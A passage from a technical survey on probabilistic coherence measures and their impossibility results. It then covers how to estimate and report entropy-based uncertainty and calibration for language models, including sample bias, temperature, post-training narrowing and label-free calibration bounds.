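Agreement among sources can be much stronger evidence when the sources are independent. Suppose a statement has a prior probability of 0.5, and each source is twice as likely to assert it if it is true as if it is false. If ten independent sources all assert it, its probability rises to 1,024/1,025, or 0.999. Bovens and Hartmann (2006) point out in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* that sources acting in unison are equivalent to a single source. In this example, a single source would raise the probability only to 0.67. Partly dependent sources would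 raise it to a value in between.

### Why some sets have no ranking

In an earlier paper, Bovens and Hartmann, in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, derive a ranking of coherence from its effect on belief. They assume independent, equally reliable sources. Let x be the probability that a source asserts a statement if it is false, divided by the probability that it does so if it is true. A perfect source has an x of 0, and a useless one has an x of 1. Let a₀, a₁ and a₂ be the prior probabilities that none, exactly one, or both of two statements are false. After both reports, Bayes' theorem gives

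P(both true) = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x²).

Each false statement contributes a factor of x because a source is less likely to assert it than a true one. Bovens and Hartmann divide this probability by the value it would have if the two statements were equivalent and a₀ were the same. The quotient shows how much the lack of full coherence lowers the probability, but it depends on x. They therefore count one set as more coherent than another only if its quotient is higher for every x between 0 and 1, and count neither as more coherent if the order changes with x.

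For pairs of statements, comparing a₁ and a₁/a₀ is enough. One pair is more coherent than another if at least one of these numbers is lower and neither is higher. In Bovens and Hartmann's example, police looking for a corpse in Tokyo have divided the map into 100 equally likely squares, and two sources each name a range of squares.

| Reports | First source | Second source | a₀ | a₁ | a₁/a₀ | Ratio | Overlap |
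|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41–60 | 51–70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 2.50 | 0.33 |
| Narrow | 50–60 | 51–61 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 8.26 | 0.83 |
| Broad | 26–60 | 41–75 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 1.63 | 0.40 |

The narrow reports are more coherent than the other two pairs by every measure. The broad reports have a higher a₁ than the original ones but a lower a₁/a₀, so neither pair ranks above the other. When x is 0.1, the quotient is 0.885 for the broad reports and 0.858 for the original ones. When x is 0.5, the order reverses, with 0.842 for the broad reports and 0.867 for the original ones. Shogenji's ratio and the overlap rank these two pairs in opposite orders.

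The method can rank the improbable and probable pairs from the first table. Both have an a₁ of 0.04, but a₁/a₀ is 0.5 for the improbable pair and 0.05 for the probable one, so the probable pair is more coherent. Overlap gives the same ranking.

### The impossibility results

Bovens and Hartmann then show that no complete ranking of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets is more likely to be true. They assume that the ranking depends only on the probabilities of the statements, and that the witnesses who report the statements are independent and equally reliable. The proof compares two sets of three statements. The last two columns give the probability that all three are true, given the reports.

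| | All true | One false | Two false | All false | After reports, x = 0.1 | After reports, x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Second set | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

Both sets have the same prior probability of being entirely true, so a difference in priors does not explain the result. After the reports, the second set is more likely to be true if the witnesses are good, and the first is if they are poor. The coherence of the statements does not depend on who reports them, so calling either set more coherent gives a wrong prediction for one kind of witness. This problem cannot arise with only two statements, because if two pairs have the same a₀, the one with the lower a₁ is always more likely to be true after the reports.

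Bovens and Hartmann conclude that the weakest assumption is that any two sets are comparable. Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, replies that a measure could avoid a false prediction about the two sets by giving them the same score, because it would then predict nothing about them.

Olsson's own theorem concerns the simplest case, in which two witnesses assert the same statement. Each witness is fully reliable with probability r and otherwise guesses, asserting the statement with a probability equal to its prior probability h. After both reports, the statement has a probability of

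(h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h)).

| Prior probability h | Shogenji's ratio | Overlap | After reports, r = 0.1 | After reports, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| 0.3 | 3.33 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

An improbable statement has a lower prior, but two sources that are merely guessing seldom agree on one, so agreement on it is stronger evidence that the sources are reliable. For any two priors below one half, agreement leaves the initially more probable statement more likely to be true if r is low enough, and the less probable one if r is high enough. A measure that scores the two cases differently must therefore be wrong for some r. Olsson extends the argument to all priors and concludes that a measure can avoid such errors only by giving every case of this kind the same score.

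This theorem does not rule out the overlap, which is always 1 when the witnesses agree completely, but the overlap also cannot distinguish a probability of 0.33 from one of 0.93. It fails when the number of witnesses varies. In Olsson's example, two people report that a die came up one, and the overlap is 1. If instead 99 people report a one and another reports a one or a two, the overlap is 0.5, although the 100 reports are much stronger evidence of a one.

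### Replies to the impossibility results

Some replies change what must be held equal in the comparison. Schupbach (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism*, argues that Bovens and Hartmann's choice of what to hold equal is not clearly appropriate and that other plausible choices avoid their result. Other replies give up the single score, as when Hartmann and Bovens (2005) treat coherence as a list of components, each of which affects how strongly one should believe the reports.

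Another reply, *The defeasible nature of coherentist justification*, accepts the theorems but argues that several existing measures still give a fallible indication of probability. The theorems rule out a guarantee, but a measure that is wrong in some cases can still be right in most.

Hartmann and Trpin tested this idea in simulations. They generated random probability distributions and sets of two to seven statements, and chose one possible world as the actual one. Every statement had a piece of true evidence that raised its probability, though the statement could still be false. They then examined how well coherence separated sets of only true statements from the rest. The overlap, two more elaborate versions of it and their combined measure all did better than chance. The combined measure and one of the elaborate versions were clearly best on larger sets, but the differences on small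 sets were not significant.

This is evidence that coherence is useful on average, but it depends on the assumption that true evidence supports every statement. With reports from unknown witnesses, that assumption is often what is in doubt. The simulations also did not include Shogenji's ratio.

### Coherence as the shape of a graph

In *Coherentism via Graphs*, Berker (2015) rejects the demand that coherence should make truth more likely. In his view, whether a belief is justified does not depend on how well the method behind it promotes true beliefs. If he is right, the impossibility results do not refute coherence theories of justification. But someone who wants to know whether John robbed the bank still needs to know whether coherence makes truth more likely.

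Berker also objects that probabilistic measures leave out experience. They give the same score to the same beliefs whatever the person sees and hears. He proposes to define coherence by the structure of a graph whose nodes are beliefs and experiences and whose arrows show support. Unlike the links in a coherence graph, an arrow can start from several nodes that support another only when taken together. This allows him to distinguish two structures:

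- In a **circular triad**, A supports B, B supports C, and C supports A.
- In an **entwined triad**, any two of the beliefs together support the third.

Berker considers a plain circle worthless. Suppose that whenever A supports B, the falsity of B supports the falsity of A. The negations of the three beliefs then form a circle in the opposite direction, so the same structure would justify both the beliefs and their negations. This argument fails against an entwined triad, because the falsity of C shows only that A and B are not both true, without showing which is false.

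Berker's trial definition counts a set of beliefs as coherent if each belief helps to support every other, always jointly with at least one more member and with no superfluous members. He admits this is too generous. Take the beliefs "I will live forever and there are infinitely many primes", "there are infinitely many primes and my son's favourite colour is red", and "my son's favourite colour is red and I will live forever". Any two of them entail the third, but that is no reason to believe any of them. The definition also allows a set of beliefs to be coherent while contradicting everything the person experiences. Berker suggests adding links for conflict as well as support, but does not develop this version.

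Shogenji's ratio has a similar weakness. If P, Q and R are independent statements, each with a probability of 0.5, then the combinations "P and Q", "Q and R" and "R and P" each have a probability of 0.25. The probability that all three combinations are true is 0.125, so the ratio is 0.125/0.25³ = 8 even though P, Q and R are unrelated. The overlap for the same combinations is only 0.25.

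## Choosing the distribution and estimating it from few samples

Entropy is calculated from a probability distribution, which the examiner chooses by deciding what counts as a separate answer, what counts as complete ignorance, how the model produces its answers, and which questions to ask. The examiner must then estimate the distribution, usually from about ten samples, and the standard estimate makes answers look less varied than they are.

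### Dividing the answers into outcomes

Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which have an entropy of 0.95 nats. If the examiner decides the last two answers mean the same thing, the probabilities become 0.6 and 0.4 and the entropy falls to 0.67 nats. Merging answers never raises the entropy, because the original entropy equals the merged entropy plus the average entropy inside the merged groups. In this example, 0.95 = 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.69.

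Examiners often divide an entropy by its maximum so that they can compare questions with different numbers of answers. The maximum is ln 3 for three answers and ln 2 for two, so merging raises the normalized score in this example from 0.86 to 0.97 and makes the same answers look more uncertain.

The way answers are divided can also determine which of two questions looks more doubtful. Suppose a model answers one question with "1 October 1998" half the time and "9 October 1998" the other half. It answers another question with "1998" nine times out of ten and "1999" once. If the day matters, the first question has an entropy of 0.69 nats and the second 0.33. If only the year matters, the first question's entropy falls to zero and the second's stays at 0.33.

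Usually a program groups the answers by meaning, and different programs produce different groups. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared several programs with a human annotator, who sorted 100 answers to each of 131 questions by meaning. When the answers to a question differed in meaning, an entailment model agreed with the annotator on 85% of pairs of answers, and GPT-4o-mini agreed on 84%. For embeddings, agreement depended on how close two answers had to be to share a group, and fell from 82% at a radius of 0.05 to 66% at 0.15.

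These questions all had several correct answers. "Name a continent on Earth", for example, has seven. A model that names each continent equally often has an entropy of ln 7, or 1.95 nats, even if it knows all seven. This entropy reflects how the model chooses among correct answers, not doubt about them. Entropy can therefore measure uncertainty about the truth only if the question has one correct answer.

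### The baseline behind an entropy

Entropy treats equal probabilities as complete ignorance. For n possible answers,

H = ln n − D(p‖uniform),

where the uniform distribution gives each answer a probability of 1/n. For the probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, this is 1.10 − 0.15 = 0.95. The uniform distribution is thus a hidden baseline, also called a reference measure.

This explains why merging reversed the order of the scores above. The baseline gave each of the three answers a probability of 1/3, so the merged pair should get 2/3. The relative entropy of (0.6, 0.4) from (1/3, 2/3) is 0.15 nats, the same as before merging. Dividing by ln 2 instead changes the baseline to (1/2, 1/2).

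The baseline is harder to overlook for quantities that vary continuously, such as length, because their entropy depends on the unit of measurement. The entropy formula for these quantities uses a probability density and an integral instead of a sum. If a model spreads its credence evenly over lengths from 0 to 1 metre, the entropy is ln 1 = 0 in metres, ln 100 = 4.61 nats in centimetres, and −6.91 nats in kilometres. Relative entropy does not depend on the unit. Relative to a baseline spread evenly from 0 to 10 metres, it is ln 10 = 2.30 nats in all three units.

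The physicist E. T. Jaynes, who proposed in 1957 that people should choose the distribution with the highest entropy that fits what they know, accordingly defined the entropy of a continuous quantity relative to a reference measure m:

H = −∫ p(x) ln(p(x)/m(x)) dx

Someone still has to choose m. The traditional rule is the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. Its critics object that the result depends on how one describes the possibilities. In the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's example, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 foot. The probability that the next cube has a side of at most half a foot is 1/2 if all side lengths are equally likely, 1/4 if all face areas are, and 1/8 if all volumes are.

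Entropy has the same problem because it depends on how the examiner describes the cubes. A belief that is uniform over side lengths has the maximum entropy, 0 nats, when the examiner describes the cubes by length. The same belief has an entropy of −0.90 nats when the examiner describes them by volume, although the maximum is still 0.

Jaynes replied that a well-posed problem contains enough information to pick out one description. His example was Joseph Bertrand's 1889 puzzle about how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. Bertrand derived answers of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 from three ways of choosing the chord. Jaynes argued in 1973 that since the puzzle does not specify the circle's size or position, moving or enlarging the circle should not affect the answer, and that only 1/2 meets this condition.

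This works for problems with clear symmetries, but most questions for a language model have none. For example, the chance that a stock rises by more than one standard deviation tomorrow is 25% if the four ranges that Andrews and Sarkar used are equally likely, 50% if "such a rise" and "no such rise" are equally likely, and 16% under a bell curve. Past frequencies are a more defensible baseline when they exist, and the relative entropy then measures how far the model's forecast departs from them.

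### Temperature

Even with the outcomes and baseline fixed, the distribution depends on the sampling settings. Raising the temperature usually increases the entropy, but *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) uses a toy language model to show that doing so can also decrease the entropy. This can happen because language models apply the temperature to one token at a time.

Suppose a model's answer is "Unknown" with probability 0.4. Otherwise it begins a sentence that names one of ten people, all equally likely.

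| Temperature | Probability of naming someone | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.21 nats |
| 1 | 0.60 | 2.05 nats |
| 2 | 0.55 | 1.96 nats |

A higher temperature makes the less likely opening, "Unknown", more common. Since nothing varies after that opening, the total entropy falls.

The best temperature for catching errors also differs between tests. In *Inv-Entropy* (2025), one performance score for semantic entropy rose steadily from 0.55 at a temperature of 0.3 to 0.77 at 1.4, but Pawar and colleagues found that higher temperatures made their best detector much worse on ambiguous questions. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) got better results with a tuned temperature than with the usual 0.5 or 1.0, but tuning normally requires questions with known answers.

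An examiner can also mix two temperatures by accident. According to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025), common interfaces, including OpenAI's, typically report token probabilities for temperature 1 whatever temperature the user sets for sampling. If a model gives "Fincher" and "Tarantino" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, the entropy is about 0.22 nats for samples drawn at temperature 0.5, but 0.50 nats when calculated from the reported probabilities.

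### Training that narrows the answers

After training a language model to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions and give preferred answers. This post-training can greatly reduce the variety of the model's answers. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to choose between A and B at random, with a 70% chance of A. It chose A in all 200 attempts. When they reversed the percentages, it chose only B, so the percentages evidently affected its choice. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of attempts. Told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52%.

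The researchers measured the errors by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It runs from 0 to 1, and the distance between 70/30 and 100/0 is 0.30. The average distance from the requested distribution was larger after post-training in all three model families for which they could make the comparison:

| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
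|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

OLMo-2's developers released a version from every stage, and the distance grew at each of the three post-training stages, from 0.24 to 0.44. Extra training on computer code did not have this effect, and a version of Qwen2.5 that received it scored 0.17.

A higher temperature cannot undo the narrowing. For some requests, GPT-4o favoured one answer so strongly that restoring a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but the interface allows at most 2. Varying the prompt works better. In a test with survey questions, Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the phrasing, and where the prompt described the person the model was to imitate. This raised the entropy by 0.42 nats on average. Raising the temperature to 1.5 added 0.07 nats, and changing only the spacing, punctuation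 and opening words added 0.003.

However, pooling answers over several wordings requires the examiner to choose the wordings and how often to use each, and the entropy depends on that choice. Suppose a model always answers "yes" to one wording and always "no" to another. The entropy of its answers is zero for each wording alone, 0.69 nats if half the prompts use each wording, and 0.33 nats if nine tenths use the first.

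### When sampling faithfulness fails

The same models can often describe the distributions they fail to produce. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write down the probabilities instead of choosing an answer, its average distance from the target distribution was 0.03. The distance was between 0.43 and 0.52 with eight prompts that asked it to choose.

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, found a more extreme case in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. When they described a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, the model gave "Heads" a probability of 67.8%. For five of six common types of distribution, the model named the type and its parameters correctly at least 90% of the time, but its samples were far from what it had described. The best training-free remedy removed only 19% of the error, and larger models of the same kind did no better. Drawing more samples could not have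 helped, because the token probabilities were wrong.

These experiments do not test sampling faithfulness directly, because the prompt states the coin's odds, whereas sampling faithfulness concerns a model's uncertainty about which answer is correct. Still, if a model's answers do not follow probabilities stated in the prompt, it would be surprising if they reliably followed credences that are not stated there. Ten identical answers from a post-trained model are therefore weak evidence of a credence near 1.

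The narrowing also affects simulated surveys. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer opinion questions as a described person, asking each question 50 times per person. For 57% of the person-question pairs, it gave the same answer every time. Combining the answers of 100 simulated people gave a distribution at a distance of 0.46 from real survey results, while asking the model directly for the distribution of opinion reduced the distance to 0.22. Asking directly is therefore the better way to get the model's estimate of how opinions vary.

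### How far the readouts disagree

Researchers can't observe a model's credences directly, so they test different measures of them by comparing the results. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with the token probability of the chosen answer for 30 models on eight multiple-choice tasks. Across individual questions, the average correlation was only 0.135, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Adding criticism, approval or irrelevant text to the prompt raised stated confidence but weakened its connection to the token probabilities.

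Part of the reason is that many models state nearly the same confidence every time. If a model reports "9 out of 10" for every answer, its stated confidence cannot correlate with any other measure. Post-training also pushes many token probabilities close to 1, which leaves little variation to compare.

Averages can hide this disagreement. The correlation rose to 0.48 when Zhang and colleagues averaged the confidence scores for each combination of task, model and prompt before computing it. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), a study of transferring beliefs between versions of a model, found a correlation of 0.974 between token probabilities and sampled answers, but this was also computed from averages, across 72 combinations of model, training stage, method and type of subject. In that study, sampling also produced larger differences between beliefs than token probabilities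 did. Two readouts can therefore rank models similarly by overall confidence but differ on which of a model's answers are doubtful.

The choice of readout can reverse the verdict on coherence. Matta and colleagues tested Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, taking 16 samples per question. They checked two rules:

- **Exclusive answers.** The credences in different answers to one question must add up to 1. Shares of samples always do. With the other two readouts, the sums were off by more than 4 on average. This can happen if the 16 samples contain six different answers and the model rates each of them as almost certainly correct.
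- **Two-step questions.** The model should be at least as confident about the second step, once it has the answer to the first, as about the whole question. By shares of samples, it broke this rule for 31% of questions. The other readouts gave rates as low as 4.9%, but mainly because nearly every confidence was close to 1.

The 31% probably includes some reasonable answers. Suppose a model wrongly believes that Quentin Tarantino directed *Fight Club* and is sure that Tarantino was born in Knoxville. Asked where the film's director was born, it will confidently name Knoxville. If it is then told that David Fincher directed the film, it may be less sure of the birthplace. A coherent reasoner could also lose confidence after learning this.

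Rewording also affects the readouts. For the same model, the share of samples that gave its most common answer changed by an average of 0.16 between two wordings of a factual question. Matta and colleagues also tested nine other models on smaller groups of questions, and the average spread across several wordings was between 0.25 and 0.68. In six of these models, the spread grew from 0.44 with four samples to 0.51 with 16, so random variation is unlikely to explain it.

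Smolin and Wilder offer a more favourable explanation for some of the disagreement. In weaker models, different kinds of response sometimes reflected the same underlying number on different scales. A model with an underlying probability of 60% might bet as if it were 75%. The readouts would then give different values but rank the cases in the same order, so they could pass a comparison of ranks and still fail a check of the probability rules. These differences were much smaller in the most capable models.

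*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) bases another test on a model's actions. If a stated probability is the belief behind the model's choices, those choices should add no information about the outcome. Suppose a model gives 100 patients the same 30% chance of kidney disease but recommends a test for only half of them. If the patients it selects turn out to be ill more often than the rest, the model used information that its stated 30% left out. Smolin and Wilder applied this test to the belief they inferred from all of a model's responses, and found that the choices of capable models added little information. The test needs the true outcomes, so it can validate a readout only where labels exist.

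### The question set and its weights

A score for a whole system also depends on which questions the examiner asks and how much weight each one gets. Suppose two systems assign credences to statements and their negations, and the examiner records how far each pair of credences is from summing to 1.

| | Average gap on weather | Average gap on medicine | Overall, 80% weather | Overall, half and half |
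|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.036 | 0.060 |
| System B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

System A looks more consistent if most of the questions are about the weather, and System B does if the two subjects count equally. Neither result is more correct in general. A hospital should give most of the weight to medical questions, and a developer might use the mix of questions that users actually ask. The arbitrage profit in effect takes the largest gap, so it doesn't require a choice of weights, but the evaluator still has to choose which questions to include.

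Leaving out a single group of questions can change a conclusion. Zhang and colleagues examined whether stated confidence follows token probabilities more closely on easier tasks. Across all eight tasks, the slope was 0.36, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. When they left out one task, about humorous changes to names, the slope was 1.07 and statistically significant. They treated the second result only as a check on the first.

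Questions can also drop out without anyone choosing to remove them. Matta and colleagues exclude refusals and answers that exceed the length limit. If a model refuses mostly when it is unsure, the remaining answers will make it look more confident than it is.

### Why small samples make the entropy too low

The usual estimate of entropy treats the observed shares of the answers as their true probabilities, which makes it too low on average. Suppose a model's answers are equally likely to have any of four meanings, so the true entropy is ln 4 = 1.39 nats. With five independent samples, the estimate averages about 1.01 nats.

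| How the five samples divide | Chance of this | Estimated entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4% | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 5.9% | 0.50 nats |
| 3, 2 | 11.7% | 0.67 nats |
| 3, 1, 1 | 23.4% | 0.95 nats |
| 2, 2, 1 | 35.2% | 1.05 nats |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 23.4% | 1.33 nats |

The average estimate is 1.01 nats. The highest possible estimate is only 1.33 nats, because five samples can't divide equally among four meanings. In more than three quarters of cases, at least one meaning does not appear.

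A standard approximation for the shortfall is (K − 1)/(2n), where K is the number of possible meanings and n is the number of samples. In this example, the formula gives 0.30 nats, somewhat less than the actual 0.37. With ten samples it gives 0.15. The examiner can't simply add this amount to the estimate, because K is usually unknown.

In real tests, the entropy estimate can keep rising well beyond ten samples. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) grouped GPT-4o's solutions to 175 programming problems by meaning. The average entropy rose from 1.22 with five samples to 2.23 with 30, and then grew much more slowly. A cutoff chosen for five samples would therefore flag far too many problems if used with 30.

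No correction can remove the error completely. McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, cite a 2003 result by Liam Paninski that in general no estimator of entropy is unbiased, meaning correct on average for every distribution. For example, when there are two possible answers with probabilities p and 1 − p, the average of any estimate from a fixed number of samples is a polynomial in p, such as 2p − 2p². The entropy contains logarithms and is not a polynomial, so the two cannot be equal for every p.

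### Corrections for unseen answers

Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate the diversity of a forest's insects from a small catch. They use the number of species they have seen only once to estimate how much they have missed. If many species appear only once, there are probably others they haven't seen.

Take the ten answers about the drug sotorasib from earlier, which divided 7, 2 and 1. One of the ten had a meaning that appeared only once, so the Good–Turing formula estimates that unseen meanings have a total probability of 1/10. The Chao–Shen correction then makes two adjustments:

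1. It multiplies the observed shares by 0.9, which gives 0.63, 0.18 and 0.09.
2. It divides each meaning's contribution to the entropy by the chance that this meaning would appear at least once in ten samples. This chance is almost 1 for the first meaning, 0.86 for the second and 0.61 for the third.

The corrected entropy is 0.29 + 0.36 + 0.35 = 1.00 nats, compared with 0.80 before.

The formula fails when every answer is different, because it then gives the unseen meanings a total probability of 1. It also changes nothing when no meaning appears exactly once. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with a second estimate of the number of possible meanings (the "semantic alphabet size"), based on a similarity graph of the answers. Their hybrid method normally uses the larger of the two estimates, but it uses the graph estimate alone if all the answers differ.

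They tested the corrections on five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Since the true entropy is unknown, they compared each estimate from ten samples with an entropy calculated from 100. The table shows the range of mean squared errors across the five models.

| Questions | Count-based | Chao–Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.09–0.68 | 0.08–0.56 | 0.06–0.45 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.18–1.43 | 0.15–0.91 | 0.12–0.75 |
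| Several correct answers | 0.35–1.91 | 0.29–1.58 | 0.24–0.73 |
| BioASQ | 1.64–2.04 | 0.96–1.31 | 0.69–0.83 |

The hybrid method had the smallest error in all 20 combinations of model and question set, and on BioASQ it cut the count-based error by more than half. But it can also overestimate. For three questions, an extremely rare answer appeared within the first ten samples, and the correction greatly exaggerated the number of other answers. Token probabilities do not solve the problem, because the version of semantic entropy that uses them was too low by about the same amount.

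SENECA, McCabe and Huang's method, estimates the total probability of the unseen meanings differently. It starts with a guess m, scales down the observed shares to make room for it, and calculates how much probability a new sample of the same size would miss on average. It then adjusts m until it equals that average. For the split of 7, 2 and 1, with one unseen meaning, m is about 0.095, close to the 0.1 from the Good–Turing formula.

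The researchers tested SENECA with ten samples from each of 72 artificial distributions of eight types. When there were more than ten possible outcomes, the root mean square error ranged from 0.81 to 1.39 nats for the count-based estimate, depending on the type, and from 0.49 to 0.60 for SENECA. With ten outcomes or fewer, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.37 for the count-based estimate and from 0.25 to 0.33 for SENECA. An error of half a nat is still large, since the scale for ten samples runs from 0 to 2.30 nats.

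Better estimates of entropy have done little to improve the detection of wrong answers. On five language models and six question sets, SENECA and four other corrected estimators had average AUROCs within 0.001 of each other, slightly above that of semantic entropy. In both papers, the graph-based estimate of the number of meanings, which is not an entropy, did better than SENECA and the hybrid entropy. Detection depends only on how the questions are ranked, so an error that lowers all the scores by a similar amount has little effect. The corrections matter more when the value itself is used, for example to compare tests with different numbers of samples. They still give ten identical answers an entropy of zero, because such a sample contains no evidence of unseen answers.

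### Small samples make coherent systems look incoherent

Sampling error has the opposite effect on measures of coherence. Suppose a model says "yes" half the time when asked whether A is true, and half the time when asked whether A is false. Its shares are perfectly coherent. But if an examiner takes ten samples per question, the sum of the two estimated shares will differ from 1 by 0.18 on average, which gives an arbitrage profit of 0.09. With 100 samples per question, the average gap is still 0.06.

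Too few samples can thus make a model look both more certain and less coherent than it is. An examiner can estimate the second effect by asking every question twice, as Li and colleagues did to find the noise floor for Jev.

### What to report with a score

Someone who wants to repeat a measurement needs to know every choice that could have changed it.

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
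| The exact formula and the unit | Some studies leave out the weights when they average −ln p over the groups |
| The rule for grouping answers, and the program that applies it | A different radius for embeddings cut agreement with a human from 82% to 66% |
| The baseline, for any normalised or continuous score | Dividing by the maximum can reverse an order |
| The model's version and its stage of training | Post-training narrows the answers |
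| The temperature, and any limit on which tokens the model may use | Reported token probabilities may belong to a different temperature |
| The full prompts, and the weights of different wordings | Rewording can change the entropy more than the temperature does |
| The readout, and how its values are distributed | Values that are nearly all close to 1 pass some coherence checks automatically |
| The questions, their weights, and the number excluded | Different weights can change which system looks better |
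| The number of samples, the estimator, and the noise floor | Few samples lower the entropy and raise the incoherence |

Researchers who also claim that the score detects errors have to explain how they decided which answers were correct. McCabe and colleagues found several methods in use, including word overlap with a reference answer and ratings from a language model.

A complete description may still not be enough to reproduce a score, because companies withdraw their models. McCabe and colleagues could not use the GPT-3.5 model that had judged entailment for Farquhar and colleagues, so they used GPT-4o-mini instead. Publishing the raw answers with the score lets others regroup them and recalculate the entropy after the original model is withdrawn.

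## What coherence reveals about calibration

Even without knowing the correct answers, we can prove that a system is miscalibrated from some patterns of incoherence in its beliefs. But we can't prove that it is calibrated this way, because a perfectly coherent system can still be miscalibrated.

### Neither property guarantees the other

A coherent system can be wrong throughout. A forecaster who gives rain a 90% chance and no rain a 10% chance every day has coherent credences, even in a desert where it rains one day in a hundred.

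A calibrated system can be useless, like a forecaster who says 30% every day because it rains on 30% of days, which doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A language model that always reports its overall accuracy, say 0.6, as its confidence is also calibrated, but Matta and colleagues point out that it can still be incoherent. If it answers "1901" on one attempt and "1902" on another, its credences in two incompatible answers add up to 1.2. The model is also calibrated only for one mix of questions. If it gets 90% of the geography questions right and 30% of an equal number of chemistry questions, a confidence of 0.6 is off by 0.3 in both subjects.

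Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, gives an example in which the answers to each question are calibrated but clash every time. There are two kinds of case, equally common:

| Credence in A | Credence in not-A | Sum | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | not-A |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | A |

A system can be perfectly calibrated on both A and not-A even though its two credences never add up to 1. This happens, for example, if its credence in A is 1 whenever A happens and 0 whenever it doesn't, while its credence in not-A is always 0.5 and not-A happens half the time.

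Calibration does require coherence on average, because the average of a calibrated set of credences equals the frequency of the event, and frequencies obey the rules of probability. In the example, the two sums average 1. TypeSafe describes Jev as calibrated in its documentation but advises users not to rely on arithmetic relations between separate questions. Kato observes that these statements can both be true, because calibrated answers can be inconsistent on a single input. But Li and colleagues found that Jev's credences in three exclusive labels added up to 1.14 on average, and an inconsistency that remains after averaging is evidence that at least some of the credences were miscalibrated.

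### How much miscalibration an examiner can prove without labels

Kato calculates the largest calibration error that an examiner can prove from a system's answers and the logical relations between the questions. The result depends on how strictly one defines calibration. Kato distinguishes three levels:

- **Mean.** The average credence in an event must equal the event's overall frequency.
- **Marginal.** Among the cases with the same credence in an event, the event must happen that often. This is the usual meaning of calibration.
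- **Joint.** The same must hold among the cases in which the credences on all the questions are the same.

At each level, the error is the average gap between credence and frequency, with fixed weights for the questions. Since the examiner does not know the outcomes, Kato looks for the outcomes that would make the system's error as small as possible. The actual error must be at least that large. Kato calls this bound sharp because nobody could prove a larger error from the same information.

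The following example has four equally common cases and gives both questions a weight of one half.

| Case | Credence in A | Credence in not-A | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

At the mean level, the provable error is 0, because both credences average 0.5. At the marginal level, the error is smallest if A happens only in cases 2 and 4. The credences in A are then perfectly calibrated, and so is the 0.5 for not-A. But not-A always happens when its credence is 0.75 and never when its credence is 0.25, so these two credences are each off by 0.25. Averaged over four cases and two questions, the error is (0.25 + 0.25)/8 = 1/16. At the joint level, the provable error is 3/16.

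Betting explains the difference between the last two figures. Kato proves that, when the answers take finitely many values, the provable error equals the largest average profit that a gambler can guarantee by trading up to one ticket on each question, with profits weighted the same way as the questions. At the joint level, the gambler sees both prices before trading. In case 1, the gambler buys both tickets for 0.5 in total and collects 1. In case 2, the gambler sells both for 1.5 in total and pays out 1. Cases 3 and 4 each yield a profit of 0.25. With weights of one half, the average profit is (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.125)/4 = 3/16.

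At the marginal level, the gambler must decide on each ticket from its price alone. A ticket on not-A costs 0.5 in both case 1 and case 2, so the gambler can't tell whether to buy or sell it. Only cases 3 and 4 yield a guaranteed profit, and the average falls to 1/16.

The joint figure is also the average distance of the answers from the coherent set. An examiner who reported that distance as the system's ordinary calibration error would be claiming three times the error that can be proved from the answers. Andrews and Sarkar define arbitrage profit with a limit on the gambler's total stake instead of the stake on each question, and they did not connect it to calibration error.

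Even a valid bound does not identify the faulty answer. If a system gives A and not-A an average credence of 0.8 each, the provable error is 0.3, meaning that at least one of the two answers must be off by at least that much. Either could be the calibrated one. Neither answer alone would prove an error, because an event that is neither certain nor impossible might happen exactly as often as the system says.

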